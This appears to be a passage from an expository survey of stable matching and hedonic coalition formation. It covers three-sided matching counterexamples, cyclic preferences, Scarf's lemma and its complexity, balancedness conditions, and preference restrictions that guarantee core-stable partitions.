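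Alkan published the first example without a stable matching in 1988, with three agents on each side. Ng and Hirschberg (1988), in *Complexity of the stable marriage and stable roommate problems in three dimensions*, found a smaller one with two on each side. Each agent ranks the four pairs it could join:

| Agent | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| m₁ | w₁d₂, w₁d₁, w₂d₂, w₂d₁ |
| m₂ | w₂d₂, w₁d₁, w₂d₁, w₁d₂ |
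| w₁ | m₂d₁, m₁d₂, m₁d₁, m₂d₂ |
| w₂ | m₂d₁, m₁d₁, m₂d₂, m₁d₂ |
| d₁ | m₁w₂, m₁w₁, m₂w₁, m₂w₂ |
| d₂ | m₁w₁, m₂w₂, m₁w₂, m₂w₁ |

There are four ways to form two families, and each has a blocking triple. The last column gives the matching that results if that triple forms a family and the remaining three agents form the other.

| Matching | Blocking triple | Next matching |
|---|---|---|
| P: m₁w₁d₁, m₂w₂d₂ | m₁w₁d₂ | Q |
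| Q: m₁w₁d₂, m₂w₂d₁ | m₂w₁d₁ | R |
| R: m₁w₂d₂, m₂w₁d₁ | m₂w₂d₂ | P |
| S: m₁w₂d₁, m₂w₁d₂ | m₁w₁d₂ | Q |

In P, for instance, m₁ and w₁ would both like to replace d₁ with d₂, and d₂ likes m₁ and w₁ best. These changes lead from P to Q to R and back to P, much as the three flatmates keep leaving one another.

Some of these preferences are odd, since agent m₂ prefers w₁ to w₂ when the dog is d₁ but w₂ to w₁ when it is d₂. Instability does not require such reversals. Alkan's example also has no stable matching, and its preferences are additively separable, which rules reversals out.

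Ng and Hirschberg also proved that deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-complete for three-sided matching, as did Subramanian independently. Ng and Hirschberg start from the known NP-complete problem of deciding, given three equally large sets and a list of permitted triples, whether one can choose permitted triples that include every element exactly once.

Ng and Hirschberg add six agents whose rankings force m₁, w₁ and d₁ into the same family in every stable matching. Because w₁ and d₁ like that family least, they would leave with any other man who wanted them. Every other man ranks w₁d₁ just below his permitted pairs and two pairs of dummy agents. If he got anything worse, he would form a blocking family with w₁ and d₁. A stable matching can therefore exist only if the permitted triples can cover everyone, and they show that one does exist in that case.

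The same result holds for roommates in threes, where 3n students form n work groups and any three may work together. Each student ranks (3n − 1)(3n − 2)/2 pairs of classmates, which is 28 pairs for nine students. Ng and Hirschberg turn a three-sided problem into one of this kind by putting each agent's original ranking at the top of its list and all other pairs below. Every group in a stable assignment must then have one man, one woman and one dog, because otherwise some man, woman and dog would all be in other kinds of groups and would prefer to be together.

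Danilov found a three-sided problem that always has a stable matching. Each man cares first about which woman he is with, each woman cares first about which man she is with, and the dogs may have any preferences. Running the Gale–Shapley algorithm twice solves it:

1. Match the men with the women, using only their preferences about each other.
2. Match the resulting couples with the dogs, letting the man in each couple decide which dogs the couple prefers.

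No family can block the result. If a blocking family's man and woman were not already a couple, both would have to prefer each other to their partners, which contradicts the stability of the first matching. If they were already a couple, the man and the dog would both gain from the change, which contradicts the stability of the second. The woman may dislike the couple's dog, but she cannot form a blocking family without a man who also gains.

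### Knuth's question about cyclic preferences

Another restriction, which Ng and Hirschberg attribute to Knuth, makes preferences cyclic. Men care only about the woman in their family, women only about the dog, and dogs only about the man, so each agent ranks n others instead of n² pairs. The members of a blocking family must come from three different families, because if two came from the same one, one of them would keep the partner they care about and gain nothing. With two agents of each kind there are only two families, so every matching is stable.

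For more than a decade the evidence suggested that a stable matching always exists. Boros and colleagues proved it in 2004 for three agents of each kind. In 2006 Eriksson, Sjöstrand and Strimling proved it for four and conjectured it for every number. Pashkovich and Poirrier (2018), in *Three-dimensional Stable Matching with Cyclic Preferences*, proved that with five there are at least two stable matchings. Woeginger's survey lists proving that a stable solution always exists as a "hard and outstanding" problem.

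Lam and Plaxton (2019), in *On the Existence of Three-Dimensional Stable Matchings with Cyclic Preferences*, showed that a stable matching does not always exist in three-sided matching with cyclic preferences, even when every agent ranks all possible partners. They started from an example by Biró and McDermid with six agents of each kind and no stable matching, in which agents may find some partners unacceptable and stay single. They then converted it into an example with complete rankings.

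They replaced each agent with a group of fifteen, made up of the agent and fourteen dummies. The agent ranks its acceptable partners first, then the dummies in its own group, then everyone else. If it does not get an acceptable partner in a stable matching, its whole family comes from its own group, which amounts to staying single. A stable matching of the large problem would therefore give one for the small problem. Since the small problem has none, neither does the large one. The resulting counterexample has 6 × 15 = 90 agents of each kind, far more than Pashkovich and Poirrier could search by computer. The same construction also proves that deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-complete for cyclic preferences.

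Smaller counterexamples followed. *Minimal instances with no weakly stable matching for three-sided problem* (2021) showed that when agents may refuse partners, three of each kind are enough to rule out stability, and two are not. In one such example the acceptable partners, from best to worst, are:

| Men | Women | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| m₁: w₁, w₃ | w₁: d₁, d₂ | d₁: m₂ |
| m₂: w₂, w₁ | w₂: d₂, d₃, d₁ | d₂: m₁, m₂ |
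| m₃: w₂ | w₃: d₃ | d₃: m₁, m₃ |

Only seven families are acceptable to all their members, and at most two of them can exist at once. That leaves eight matchings to which no further family can be added, and each has a blocking family:

| Matching | Blocking family |
|---|---|
| m₁w₁d₂, m₂w₂d₁ | m₃w₂d₃ |
| m₁w₁d₂, m₃w₂d₃ | m₂w₁d₁ |
| m₁w₃d₃, m₂w₁d₁ | m₂w₂d₂ |
| m₁w₃d₃, m₂w₁d₂ | m₂w₂d₁ |
| m₁w₃d₃, m₂w₂d₁ | m₁w₁d₂ |
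| m₁w₃d₃, m₂w₂d₂ | m₁w₁d₂ |
| m₂w₁d₁, m₃w₂d₃ | m₁w₃d₃ |
| m₂w₁d₂, m₃w₂d₃ | m₁w₃d₃ |

With Lam and Plaxton's groups of fifteen, this example gives a counterexample with 45 agents of each kind. *Instances of small size with no weakly stable matching for three-sided problem* (Lerner, 2021) reduces this to 24 by using seven dummies per agent instead of fourteen, and then to 20 by having two pairs of agents share their dummies. This is the smallest counterexample now known. A stable matching always exists with five agents of each kind, so the smallest possible counterexample has between 6 and 20.

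Counterexamples may still be rare. Pittel proved that the average number of stable matchings under random cyclic preferences grows at least as fast as n² ln² n, and Lerner suspects that the share of problems with no stable matching tends to zero as n grows. The high average does not prove this, because a few problems with very many stable matchings could produce it. If Lerner is right, large random problems with cyclic families almost always have a stable matching, whereas large random roommates problems almost never do.

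### Friends in threes and overlapping groups

Additively separable preferences also shorten the rankings for groups of three. McKay and Manlove (2021), in *The Three-Dimensional Stable Roommates Problem with Additively Separable Preferences*, proved that a stable division into triples may still not exist. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even if every value is 0 or 1, so each agent only lists its friends. If friendship is also mutual, a stable division always exists, and an algorithm finds one in polynomial time.

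Berger and Holzman (2026), in *A sharp bound on the integrality gap in the 3-set cover problem*, keep arbitrary strict preferences over triples but allow the triples to overlap. They call a set of triples stable if every possible triple has a member who belongs to a chosen triple they like at least as much. They prove that n agents always have a stable set of at most n/2 triples, compared with the n/3 triples in a division into separate groups.

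Their example showing that n/2 cannot be lowered has four agents in a circle. Each agent's favourite triple leaves out the next agent, and its least favourite leaves out the previous one. No single triple is stable. If agents 1, 2 and 3 form a group, then 1 and 2 would both rather have 4 than 3, and 4 would otherwise be alone. The two triples 123 and 134 together are stable, with agents 1 and 3 in both. For pairs, the corresponding limit is higher, at 2n/3. The three flatmates reach it, since they need two pairs, such as 12 and 23.

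The proof begins with a theorem of Aharoni and Fleiner, based on Scarf's lemma, a combinatorial result from game theory. The theorem guarantees a stable solution in which agents divide their time between triples, for example spending half in each of two. Berger and Holzman then show that at most n/2 of these triples can be chosen to include everyone whose time is fully taken up, and that the chosen triples form a stable set. Their result could suit study groups or committees, where one person can belong to two at once, but it does not give a partition.

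## Is there a common reason why stable partitions fail to exist?

The games of the flatmates, the four roommates, and the families of men, women and dogs have no stable partition, but each has a stable solution if agents may divide their time between coalitions. Scarf's 1967 lemma guarantees such a solution in every hedonic game. A core-stable partition exists exactly when one of these solutions has every agent spend all their time in one coalition.

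### Dividing time between coalitions

Suppose each coalition S has a weight w(S) between 0 and 1, the share of the time for which S exists. An agent on its own counts as a coalition of one, so the weights of the coalitions that contain any given agent add up to 1. The weights are stable if every coalition S has a member who spends all its time in coalitions it likes at least as much as S. If all the weights are 0 or 1, this is the definition of core stability.

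For the flatmates, put weight ½ on each of the three pairs. Agent 1 then spends half its time with 2 and half with 3, and the others also split their time between two flats. Each of the seven coalitions has a member who would not gain from it:

| Coalition | A member who would not gain | That member's time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | Half in 23, which it prefers, and half in 12 |
| 23 | 3 | Half in 13, which it prefers, and half in 23 |
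| 13 | 1 | Half in 12, which it prefers, and half in 13 |
| 1, 2 or 3 alone | The agent itself | All in pairs, which it prefers |
| 123 | Any of the three | All in pairs, which it prefers |

Ng and Hirschberg's market with two men, two women and two dogs also has a stable fractional solution, which gives weight ½ to each of the families m₁w₁d₂, m₂w₁d₁, m₂w₂d₂ and m₁w₂d₁. Everyone belongs to two of these families, and each of the eight possible families has a member who likes it no better than either of the two weighted families they belong to. The first three are the blocking families that lead from one matching to the next in a cycle. Any two of the four share a member, so no matching contains two of them.

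### Scarf's lemma

Scarf's lemma starts from a table of non-negative numbers in which every column has a positive entry. Each row has a limit and a strict ranking of the columns where its entry is positive. Scarf proved that one can always put weights on the columns so that no row's weighted total exceeds its limit and every column is dominated by at least one row. A row dominates a column if its entry there is positive, its total has reached the limit, and it ranks every column that contributes to its total at least as high as that column.

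*On a lemma of Scarf* (Aharoni and Fleiner, 2001) applies the lemma to groups. The rows are agents, the columns are coalitions, and an entry is 1 if the agent belongs to the coalition and 0 otherwise. Each agent's limit is one unit of time. The lemma's weights are a stable division of the agents' time among coalitions. As in the marriage problem, one can break ties in any way.

Scarf's proof is also a procedure, which *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs* (Chandrasekaran, Faenza and colleagues, 2024) describes as two alternating exchanges. It keeps two lists of n coalitions each. The coalitions on the first list can be given weights that fill every agent's time. For the second list, each agent also ranks the coalitions it does not belong to, placing them above all the coalitions it belongs to. Every coalition must then have an agent who ranks everything on the list at least as high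 as that coalition.

At the start, the lists differ in one coalition. The procedure adds the second list's extra coalition to the first, which forces another one out. If that one is also on the second list, it leaves there too, and exactly one coalition can replace it. Once the lists agree, their weights are a stable solution. For the flatmates, leaving out 123 because nobody would accept it, this takes three steps:

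| Stage | First list, with weights | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (1), 2 (1), 3 (1) | 2, 3, 23 |
| 23 enters the first list, 2 leaves | 1 (1), 3 (0), 23 (1) | 3, 23, 13 |
| 13 enters, 3 leaves | 1 (1), 13 (0), 23 (1) | 23, 13, 12 |
| 12 enters, 1 leaves | 12 (½), 13 (½), 23 (½) | 12, 13, 23 |

### Whole weights, halves and thirds

If a stable solution is the average of two other ways of dividing time, both of those are stable too. For example, suppose four roommates in a circle have a stable solution that puts weight ½ on each neighbouring pair. This solution is the average of the matchings {12, 34} and {14, 23}, so both matchings are stable. We can therefore always choose a stable solution that is not an average of others.

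In a two-sided market of couples, all solutions of this kind have whole weights, which gives another proof that stable marriages exist. Among roommates the weights are 0, ½ and 1, and the pairs with weight ½ lie on the odd cycles in Tan's arrangements. Larger groups may need other fractions. In Berger and Holzman's circle of four agents, if only triples may form, weight ⅓ on each of the four triples is stable, because every triple has a member who likes it least. No solution there that uses only whole or half weights is stable.

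### How hard is a solution to compute?

A solution always exists, so the difficulty is finding it. Computer scientists use a class called PPAD to describe such problems. In its defining problem, we are given a network of one-way links, in which every point has at most one link in and one link out, and a point where a path begins. The task is to find another end of a path. One must exist, but the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding an end. Scarf's procedure follows a path of this sort.

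Kintali and colleagues proved in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (2009) that finding a stable way of dividing time is PPAD-complete, so an efficient method for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Later work showed that the problem remains PPAD-complete even if no coalition has more than three members, or if no agent belongs to more than three of the permitted coalitions.

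### Which permitted coalitions guarantee stability?

Marriage markets have stable matchings whatever the preferences because of the restrictions on which groups may form. In 1982, Kaneko and Wooders found the general condition on a family of permitted coalitions, which always includes each agent alone. A collection of coalitions is balanced if the coalitions can be given positive weights so that, for each agent, the weights of the coalitions containing that agent add up to one. The condition is that every balanced collection of permitted coalitions contains a partition of the agents. Le Breton, Owen and Weber (1992), in *Strongly Balanced Cooperative Games*, restate Kaneko and Wooders's theorem that the core is non-empty for every assignment of payoffs to the permitted coalitions if and only if this condition holds.

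Scarf's lemma shows why the condition is enough for hedonic games. The coalitions with positive weight in a stable solution form a balanced collection. Suppose this collection contains a partition π. Every coalition S has a member i who likes each coalition in the collection that contains i at least as much as S. One of these is i's coalition in π, so S does not block π.

**Two-sided pairs** meet the condition. Le Breton and colleagues write the weights in a square table with a row and a column for each agent, entering each couple's weight in both of its cells and time alone on the diagonal. Every row and column then adds up to 1. By a theorem of Birkhoff, the table is a weighted average of tables with a single 1 in each row and column. In each of these, the 1 in a man's row is in a woman's column or his own, and no two men have the same woman. Every woman left over has time alone in the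 collection, so the result is a partition taken from it.

**Consecutive groups on a line** satisfy this condition too, as Greenberg and Weber proved in 1986. The agents might be political parties ordered from left to right, where a coalition may not skip a party. Take a coalition from the balanced collection that contains the leftmost agent, and say it ends with agent 3. It uses some of agent 3's time and none of agent 4's. Agents 3 and 4 have the same amount of time to fill, so the collection must also have a coalition that contains 4 but not 3. Because coalitions are consecutive, it must begin at 4. Repeating this step until every agent is covered gives a partition.

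Connected groups on a tree work in the same way. Here agents can communicate only along certain links, which form no cycle, and a group can form only if links within it connect all its members. We choose coalitions from the collection one at a time, starting with one that contains some given agent and moving outwards. If agent j is already in a chosen coalition and its neighbour k is not, the collection has a coalition that contains k without j. That coalition is connected, so it lies entirely on k's side of the link and overlaps nothing chosen so far. Demange proved this independently in 1990. If the flatmates could communicate only through agent 2, the pair 13 could not form, and {23, 1} would be stable because 13 was the only coalition that blocked it.

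Le Breton and colleagues also show that the guarantee fails whenever the links contain a cycle. For a cycle of k agents, take the k coalitions that each leave out one agent, and give each coalition the weight 1/(k − 1). The weights of the coalitions containing any given agent add up to 1, but any two coalitions overlap. Preferences like those in Berger and Holzman's circle then rule out a stable partition, because whenever the coalition without agent j forms, the coalition without the agent before j blocks it.

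If only pairs may form, an odd cycle of permitted pairs violates the condition. Five people in a circle can spend half their time with each neighbour, but they cannot be divided into pairs. The problem with odd cycles of roommates is therefore a case of this general condition failing.

College admissions does not meet the condition, even though stable assignments exist. Suppose college c has two places, college d has one, and the students are s and t. The coalitions {d, s}, {d, t}, {c, s, t} and {c} are balanced with weight ½ each, but no selection of them partitions the agents. So Gale and Shapley's guarantee for colleges also depends on preferences, specifically on students not caring about their classmates.

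Le Breton and colleagues prove that the Kaneko–Wooders condition is equivalent to normality, a colouring property that Lovász had studied. Each coalition is given a colour, and overlapping coalitions must have different colours, so if an agent belongs to d coalitions, at least d colours are needed. A family of coalitions is normal if, for every selection of its coalitions, the number of colours needed equals the largest number of selected coalitions that any one agent belongs to. The family formed by the three pairs of flatmates is not normal, because each agent is in two pairs but the pairs need three colours.

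### Guaranteed stability and efficient algorithms

Knowing that a stable partition exists does not always give an efficient way to find one. For connected groups on a tree, Biró, Csáji and Schlotter (2025) give a polynomial-time algorithm in *Stable Hypergraph Matching in Unimodular Hypergraphs*. Chandrasekaran and Kalathur (2026), in *Polynomial-time Stable Matching in Network Hypergraphs*, solve another class with an idea they credit to ChatGPT. In this class, the agents are the one-way links of a tree, and each coalition is a route along them. Stable marriage is an example, with the men as links into a central point and the women as links out of it, so that every couple is a route of two links.

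Csáji (2026), in *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete*, proves that this success does not extend to all families that meet the condition. The next class up is the unimodular families. A family is unimodular if every square submatrix of the 0–1 matrix showing which agents belong to which coalitions has determinant −1, 0 or 1.

| Permitted coalitions | Finding the guaranteed stable partition |
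|---|---|
| Connected groups on a tree | Polynomial time |
| Routes along the one-way links of a tree, including two-sided pairs | Polynomial time |
| Unimodular families | PPAD-complete, even with at most three members per coalition and three coalitions per agent |
| All normal families | PPAD-complete |

The running times are relative to the length of the list of permitted coalitions, which may itself be very long.

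Csáji's result also covers admissions to dual programmes in Hungary, which combine a university course with a company internship. The university and the company rank applicants separately. A stable assignment always exists. If every university and company takes only one student, an algorithm finds one in linear time, but Csáji proves that finding one is PPAD-complete when universities may have up to nine places, even if each programme still takes one student.

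### When is the stable partition unique?

Pápai (2000) shows in *Unique Stability in Simple Coalition Formation Games* that a family of permitted coalitions gives exactly one stable partition for every profile of preferences exactly when it has the single-lapping property. This property requires that any two permitted coalitions share at most one member, and that coalitions that overlap in a cycle all have the same member in common.

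Connected groups on a tree can violate the first part. Suppose 12 and 123 may both form. Agent 1 likes 123 best and then 12, agent 2 likes 12 best and then 123, and agent 3 prefers 123 to being alone. Both {123} and {12, 3} are stable, because agent 1 won't leave the trio for the pair and agent 2 won't leave the pair for the trio. Marriage violates the second part with at least two men and two women, since the four possible couples overlap in a cycle and no person belongs to all of them. This is why the men's and women's versions of the Gale–Shapley algorithm can end in different matchings.

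### Balancedness in a single game

A family of coalitions that fails the Kaneko–Wooders condition may still have a stable partition for the agents' actual preferences. Pápai (2013), in *Individual Preference Restrictions in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, distinguishes restrictions on feasible coalitions from restrictions on the whole profile of agents' preferences.

Bogomolnaia and Jackson proposed a restriction on profiles called ordinal balance. For every balanced collection, there must be a partition, possibly using coalitions from outside the collection, in which each agent is at least as well off as in the worst coalition it belongs to in that collection. A game with this property has a core-stable partition, because the earlier argument applies to the partition that ordinal balance guarantees for the balanced collection from Scarf's lemma.

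Ordinal balance is Scarf's notion of a balanced game, expressed in rankings. It is sufficient but not necessary, as Banerjee and colleagues showed with a three-agent game. The flatmates become a similar example if agent 2 now prefers living with 1 to living with 3:

| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 123 |
| 2 | 12 | 23 | 2 | 123 |
| 3 | 13 | 23 | 3 | 123 |

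Agents 1 and 2 are now each other's first choice, so {12, 3} is core-stable. But the three pairs are still a balanced collection, and ordinal balance requires a partition in which every agent does at least as well as in the worse of their two pairs. Only one pair can form at a time, which leaves the third agent alone, so the game is not ordinally balanced even though it has a core-stable partition. In games with money, by contrast, Predtetchinski and Herings (2003) note in *A necessary and sufficient condition for non-emptiness of the core* that balancedness is necessary and sufficient for a non-empty core when members can divide a coalition's earnings freely.

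Iehlé (2007), in *The core-partition of a hedonic game*, showed that a core-stable partition exists if and only if the game is pivotally balanced. This condition assigns each coalition a non-empty set of key members and counts only their time when deciding whether a collection of coalitions is balanced. A game is pivotally balanced if the key members can be chosen so that every collection balanced in this sense has a partition of the kind that ordinal balance requires.

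In the modified flatmates' game, we can choose the key members of each coalition to be those who would not gain from it compared with the stable partition {12, 3}. Agents 1 and 2 are then both key in 12, agent 1 is the only key member of 13, and agent 2 is the only key member of 23. Agent 3 is key in none of the pairs, so the three pairs no longer count as balanced and are no longer an obstacle. The same choice works in any game that has a stable partition, which proves that the condition is necessary. The condition is of limited use as a test, however, because the obvious way to choose the key members requires already knowing a stable partition.

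## Which preferences guarantee a core-stable partition?

Because pivotal balance is hard to test, researchers have looked for simpler conditions on preferences that guarantee a core-stable partition. Some conditions that seem strong do not guarantee one.

### Strong restrictions that fail

Preferences in an anonymous game, where only group size matters, are single-peaked if each agent has a favourite size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it in either direction. In voting, single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles. Banerjee and colleagues showed with a seven-agent game that they do not rule out an empty core. The following game has the same properties:

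| Agents | Group sizes, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 5, 6 | 4, 3, 5, 6, 2, 7, 1 |
| 7 | 5, 4, 3, 6, 2, 7, 1 |

Every partition has a blocking coalition, which depends on the largest group:

| Largest group | Blocking coalition |
|---|---|
| Six or seven agents | 5, 6 and 7 |
| Five, made up of 1, 2, 3, 4 and one other | 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the two agents outside the group |
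| Five, including both 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 with the two outsiders |
| Five, including 7 and only one of 5 and 6 | That one with the two outsiders |
| Four or fewer | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 |

Agents 1 to 4 want to be in the largest possible group, but they need some of the others to form it, and the others leave once the group is too large for them.

Banerjee and colleagues also found a six-agent game with an empty core that is additively separable and symmetric, so any two agents value each other equally. In the version below, the pairs 12, 34 and 56 are worth 7, the pairs 23, 45 and 16 are worth 6, and the pairs 13, 35 and 15 are worth 5. All other pairs are worth −24. No agent's positive values add up to more than 23, so anyone grouped with a −24 partner would rather be alone. That leaves these coalitions, with their values in brackets:

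| Agent | Acceptable coalitions, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 123 (12), 156 (11), 135 (10), 12 (7), 16 (6), 13 and 15 (5) |
| 2 | 123 (13), 12 (7), 23 (6) |
| 3 | 345 (12), 123 (11), 135 (10), 34 (7), 23 (6), 13 and 35 (5) |
| 4 | 345 (13), 34 (7), 45 (6) |
| 5 | 156 (12), 345 (11), 135 (10), 56 (7), 45 (6), 15 and 35 (5) |
| 6 | 156 (13), 56 (7), 16 (6) |

Any two acceptable groups of three share a member, so a partition contains at most one of them.

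| Partition contains | Blocking coalition | Why its members gain |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | 345 | 3 goes from 11 to 12, 4 from at most 6 to 13, 5 from at most 7 to 11 |
| 345 | 156 | 5 goes from 11 to 12, 6 from at most 6 to 13, 1 from at most 7 to 11 |
| 156 | 123 | 1 goes from 11 to 12, 2 from at most 6 to 13, 3 from at most 7 to 11 |
| 135 | 123 | 1 goes from 10 to 12, 2 from 0 to 13, 3 from 10 to 11 |
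| No group of three | 135 | Each goes from at most 7 to 10 |

Agents 1, 3 and 5 are in the same position as the three flatmates, because each belongs to two of the groups 123, 345 and 156, and each group loses a member to the next. Symmetric values therefore do not remove the cycle.

### A common ranking

Farrell and Scotchmer showed in 1988 that a core-stable partition exists if all agents rank coalitions in the same way, meaning that each coalition S has a score f(S) and every agent prefers coalitions with higher scores. Choose the coalition with the highest score. Its members cannot do better, so none will join a blocking coalition. Remove them and repeat with the remaining agents.

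Such a ranking arises whenever the members of a coalition divide what they produce in proportion to fixed weights. If agent i has weight wᵢ and coalition S produces y(S), then i receives wᵢ × y(S)/w(S), where w(S) is the total weight of the members. Since wᵢ is the same in every coalition, every agent prefers coalitions with a larger y(S)/w(S). Equal sharing is the case where all weights are equal.

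For example, let agent a have weight 2 and agents b and c weight 1:

| Coalition | Output | Output per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 90 | 30 |
| ac | 84 | 28 |
| abc | 112 | 28 |
| bc | 40 | 20 |
| a alone | 40 | 20 |
| b or c alone | 15 | 15 |

Agents a and b form a partnership and receive 60 and 30, while c works alone and gets 15. Together the three would produce 112 instead of 105, but a would receive only 56 and b only 28. If the proportions were not fixed, c could persuade them by accepting a smaller share.

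Distance can also provide a common ranking. Woeginger describes a roommates problem studied by Arkin and colleagues, in which people are points in space and prefer closer roommates. The closest pair moves in together, then the closest pair among the rest, and so on. This method fails for groups of three when each person wants the smallest total distance to the other two, because members of the same group can have different totals and the group then has no single score. Arkin and colleagues found an arrangement of points in the plane with no stable division into triples.

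A weaker requirement, pairwise alignment, is that any two agents rank the coalitions containing both of them in the same order. It has been important mainly in the study of hiring and college admissions.

### Top coalitions

The proof for a common ranking needs only that, at each step, the remaining agents include a group that all its members like best. Banerjee and colleagues turned this into a condition on preferences. A coalition S is a **top coalition** of a set of agents V if every member of S likes S at least as much as any other coalition it could form within V. A game has the **top-coalition property** if every non-empty set V has a top coalition. Choosing a top coalition of all the agents, removing its members and repeating with the rest then gives a core-stable partition.

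This condition is weaker than a common ranking. Suppose the three flatmates now like all living together best but otherwise keep their rankings. The flat of three is a top coalition of all three agents, and each pair is a top coalition of the set containing just those two, so the property holds. But a common ranking would have to put 12 above 13 to match agent 1, 13 above 23 to match agent 3, and 23 above 12 to match agent 2, which is impossible.

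If preferences are strict, the top-coalition property also makes the core-stable partition unique. Every core-stable partition must contain the top coalition of the full set of agents, because otherwise that coalition would block it. The same argument applies to the remaining agents, and so on until every group is fixed.

The **weak top-coalition property** allows some members to want to leave, provided they cannot do so without someone who wants to stay. A coalition S is a weak top coalition of V if one can divide its members into successive layers that meet two conditions:

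- Members of the first layer like S at least as much as any other coalition within V.
- If a member of a later layer prefers some other coalition within V, that coalition includes somebody from an earlier layer.

For example, suppose three agents have these preferences:

| Agent | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 123 | 23 | 2 |
| 3 | 23 | 123 | 13 | 3 |

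The set of all three agents has no top coalition, because each agent has a different favourite. But 123 is a weak top coalition with the layers 1, 2 and 3. Agent 2 would rather be in 12, but that needs agent 1, whose favourite is 123. Agent 3 would rather be in 23, but agent 2 prefers 123 to 23.

If every nonempty set of agents has a weak top coalition, repeatedly choosing a weak top coalition of the remaining agents and removing it gives a core-stable partition. Suppose that a coalition T blocks this partition, and let S be the first chosen coalition that shares a member with T. All of T's members were still available when S was chosen. Among the agents in both S and T, take one from the earliest possible layer of S. This agent prefers T to S, so it cannot be in the first layer, and T must include somebody from an earlier layer of S. That contradicts the choice of the agent.

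The core-stable partition is no longer guaranteed to be unique, even with strict preferences. In the example, {12, 3} is also core-stable, because agent 2 is in its favourite coalition and agent 1 would leave that coalition only for the group of three.

Marriage markets show that these conditions are not necessary. In the market with men A, B and C and women X, Y and Z, nobody's first choice ranks them first, so no couple is a top coalition. No couple is a weak top coalition either, since one partner always prefers an alternative without the other. Yet the matching AY, BZ, CX is stable.

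### Friends, enemies and favourites

Some of the short descriptions of preferences guarantee a core-stable partition by themselves. Dimitrov and colleagues proved this in 2006 for **friend-oriented** preferences, where agents prefer groups with more friends and, when the number of friends is equal, groups with fewer enemies. If an arrow runs from each agent to each of its friends, a core-stable partition puts two agents in the same group when each can reach the other by following arrows. These groups are called strongly connected components.

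To prove that the partition is core-stable, suppose that a coalition S blocks it. Arrows between different groups cannot form a cycle, because the groups in the cycle would then be a single group. Therefore, among the groups that S draws members from, at least one group C has no arrows to the others, so members of C have no friends in S outside C.

- If S leaves out part of C, some member of C in S has a friend among those left out. This agent has fewer friends in S than before, so it does not gain.
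- If S includes all of C, the members of C have the same friends as before and at least as many enemies, so they do not gain.

The resulting groups can be large, and their members can have few friends in them. Suppose ten agents sit in a circle and each regards only the next one as a friend. All ten are in one component, so the partition puts them together, and each has one friend and eight enemies. Any smaller group would leave at least one member without a friend.

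With **enemy-oriented** preferences, the same ten agents would all be alone. Here an agent would rather be alone than with any enemy, so a group can last only if all its members are friends with each other. Everyone prefers larger groups of this kind, so the agents share a common ranking. Repeatedly forming the largest group of mutual friends among the remaining agents therefore produces a core-stable partition, but finding each such group is computationally hard.

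Under **best-member** preferences, an agent compares groups by its favourite companion in each and, if that companion is the same, prefers the smaller group. Cechlárová and Hajduková showed that a core-stable partition always exists under these preferences if no agent is indifferent between two companions. To construct one, each agent points to its favourite among the remaining agents, or to itself if it would rather be alone. Because there are finitely many agents, the arrows must contain a cycle. The agents in the cycle form a coalition, and the procedure repeats with the rest.

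Suppose 1 points at 2, 2 at 3, 3 at 1, 4 at 1 and 5 at 4. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form the first group. If agent 4 prefers 5 to being alone, it then points at 5 and the two form a pair. Agents 1, 2 and 3 are already with their favourites, so they could gain only from a smaller group that still includes those favourites. No such group exists, because 1 needs 2, 2 needs 3 and 3 needs 1. The procedure is essentially Gale's top trading cycles algorithm, which finds stable exchanges when people own one house each and want to swap.

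### Top and bottom responsiveness

The proofs for friend-oriented and best-member preferences both follow arrows from agents to the people they want. Alcalde and Revilla found a condition in 2004 that covers both. They were thinking of researchers who value colleagues for how well they complement one another in a team. For a set X that contains agent i, the choice set is i's favourite coalition within X. Preferences are **top responsive** if three conditions hold:

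- Each agent has exactly one choice set in every X.
- If i prefers its choice set in X to its choice set in Y, it prefers X to Y.
- If the choice sets are the same and X is a proper subset of Y, it prefers X.

With friend-oriented preferences, the choice set consists of the agent and its friends in X. With best-member preferences, it consists of the agent and its favourite companion.

Alcalde and Revilla's Top Covering Algorithm, in a version simplified by Dimitrov and Sung, draws an arrow from each remaining agent to everyone in its choice set. It then finds the agent who can reach the fewest others by following arrows, and groups that agent with everyone it can reach into a coalition. Every member can reach all the others, because otherwise it would reach fewer agents than the one the algorithm picked. The algorithm then removes the coalition and repeats. Dimitrov and Sung proved that the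 resulting partition is in the strict core.

Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, show that the partition passes a more demanding test than the core if choice sets are mutual, meaning that i is in j's choice set whenever j is in i's. Nobody can then gain even if several agents move at once, each to any group, without asking permission. For the four roommates in a circle from earlier, agents 2 and 4 would both gain by swapping rooms in the matching {12, 34}. That matching is still in the strict core and Nash-stable, because neither test allows two people to swap places.

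In 2010, Suzuki and Sung introduced a condition for pessimistic agents that is now called **bottom responsiveness**. An avoid set of agent i in a coalition X is a subset of X containing i that i likes least. Agent i prefers X to Y if every avoid set in X is better for i than every avoid set in Y. If X and Y have an avoid set in common, i likes the larger coalition at least as much as the smaller one. Enemy-oriented preferences are an example, where the avoid set consists of the agent and its enemies in X.

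Aziz and Brandl prove that bottom-responsive games always have a partition in which no set of agents can all gain by moving with the consent of everyone in the groups they join. Such a partition is both core-stable and individually stable. To find one, they consider the partitions in which no agent would rather be alone than in their group or any part of it that includes them. Among these, they choose one whose largest group is as large as possible, then whose second-largest group is as large as possible, and so on.

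Suppose an agent could gain by joining another group whose members agree. The new partition would still meet the condition, and the agent's new group would be larger than its old one. For example, if the groups had three, three and two members and an agent moved from one group of three to the other, the sizes would become four, two and two. The new partition would then come before the one we chose, a contradiction. The same reasoning covers several agents moving together. It also shows that if everyone starts alone and agents make such moves whenever they can, the process must end.

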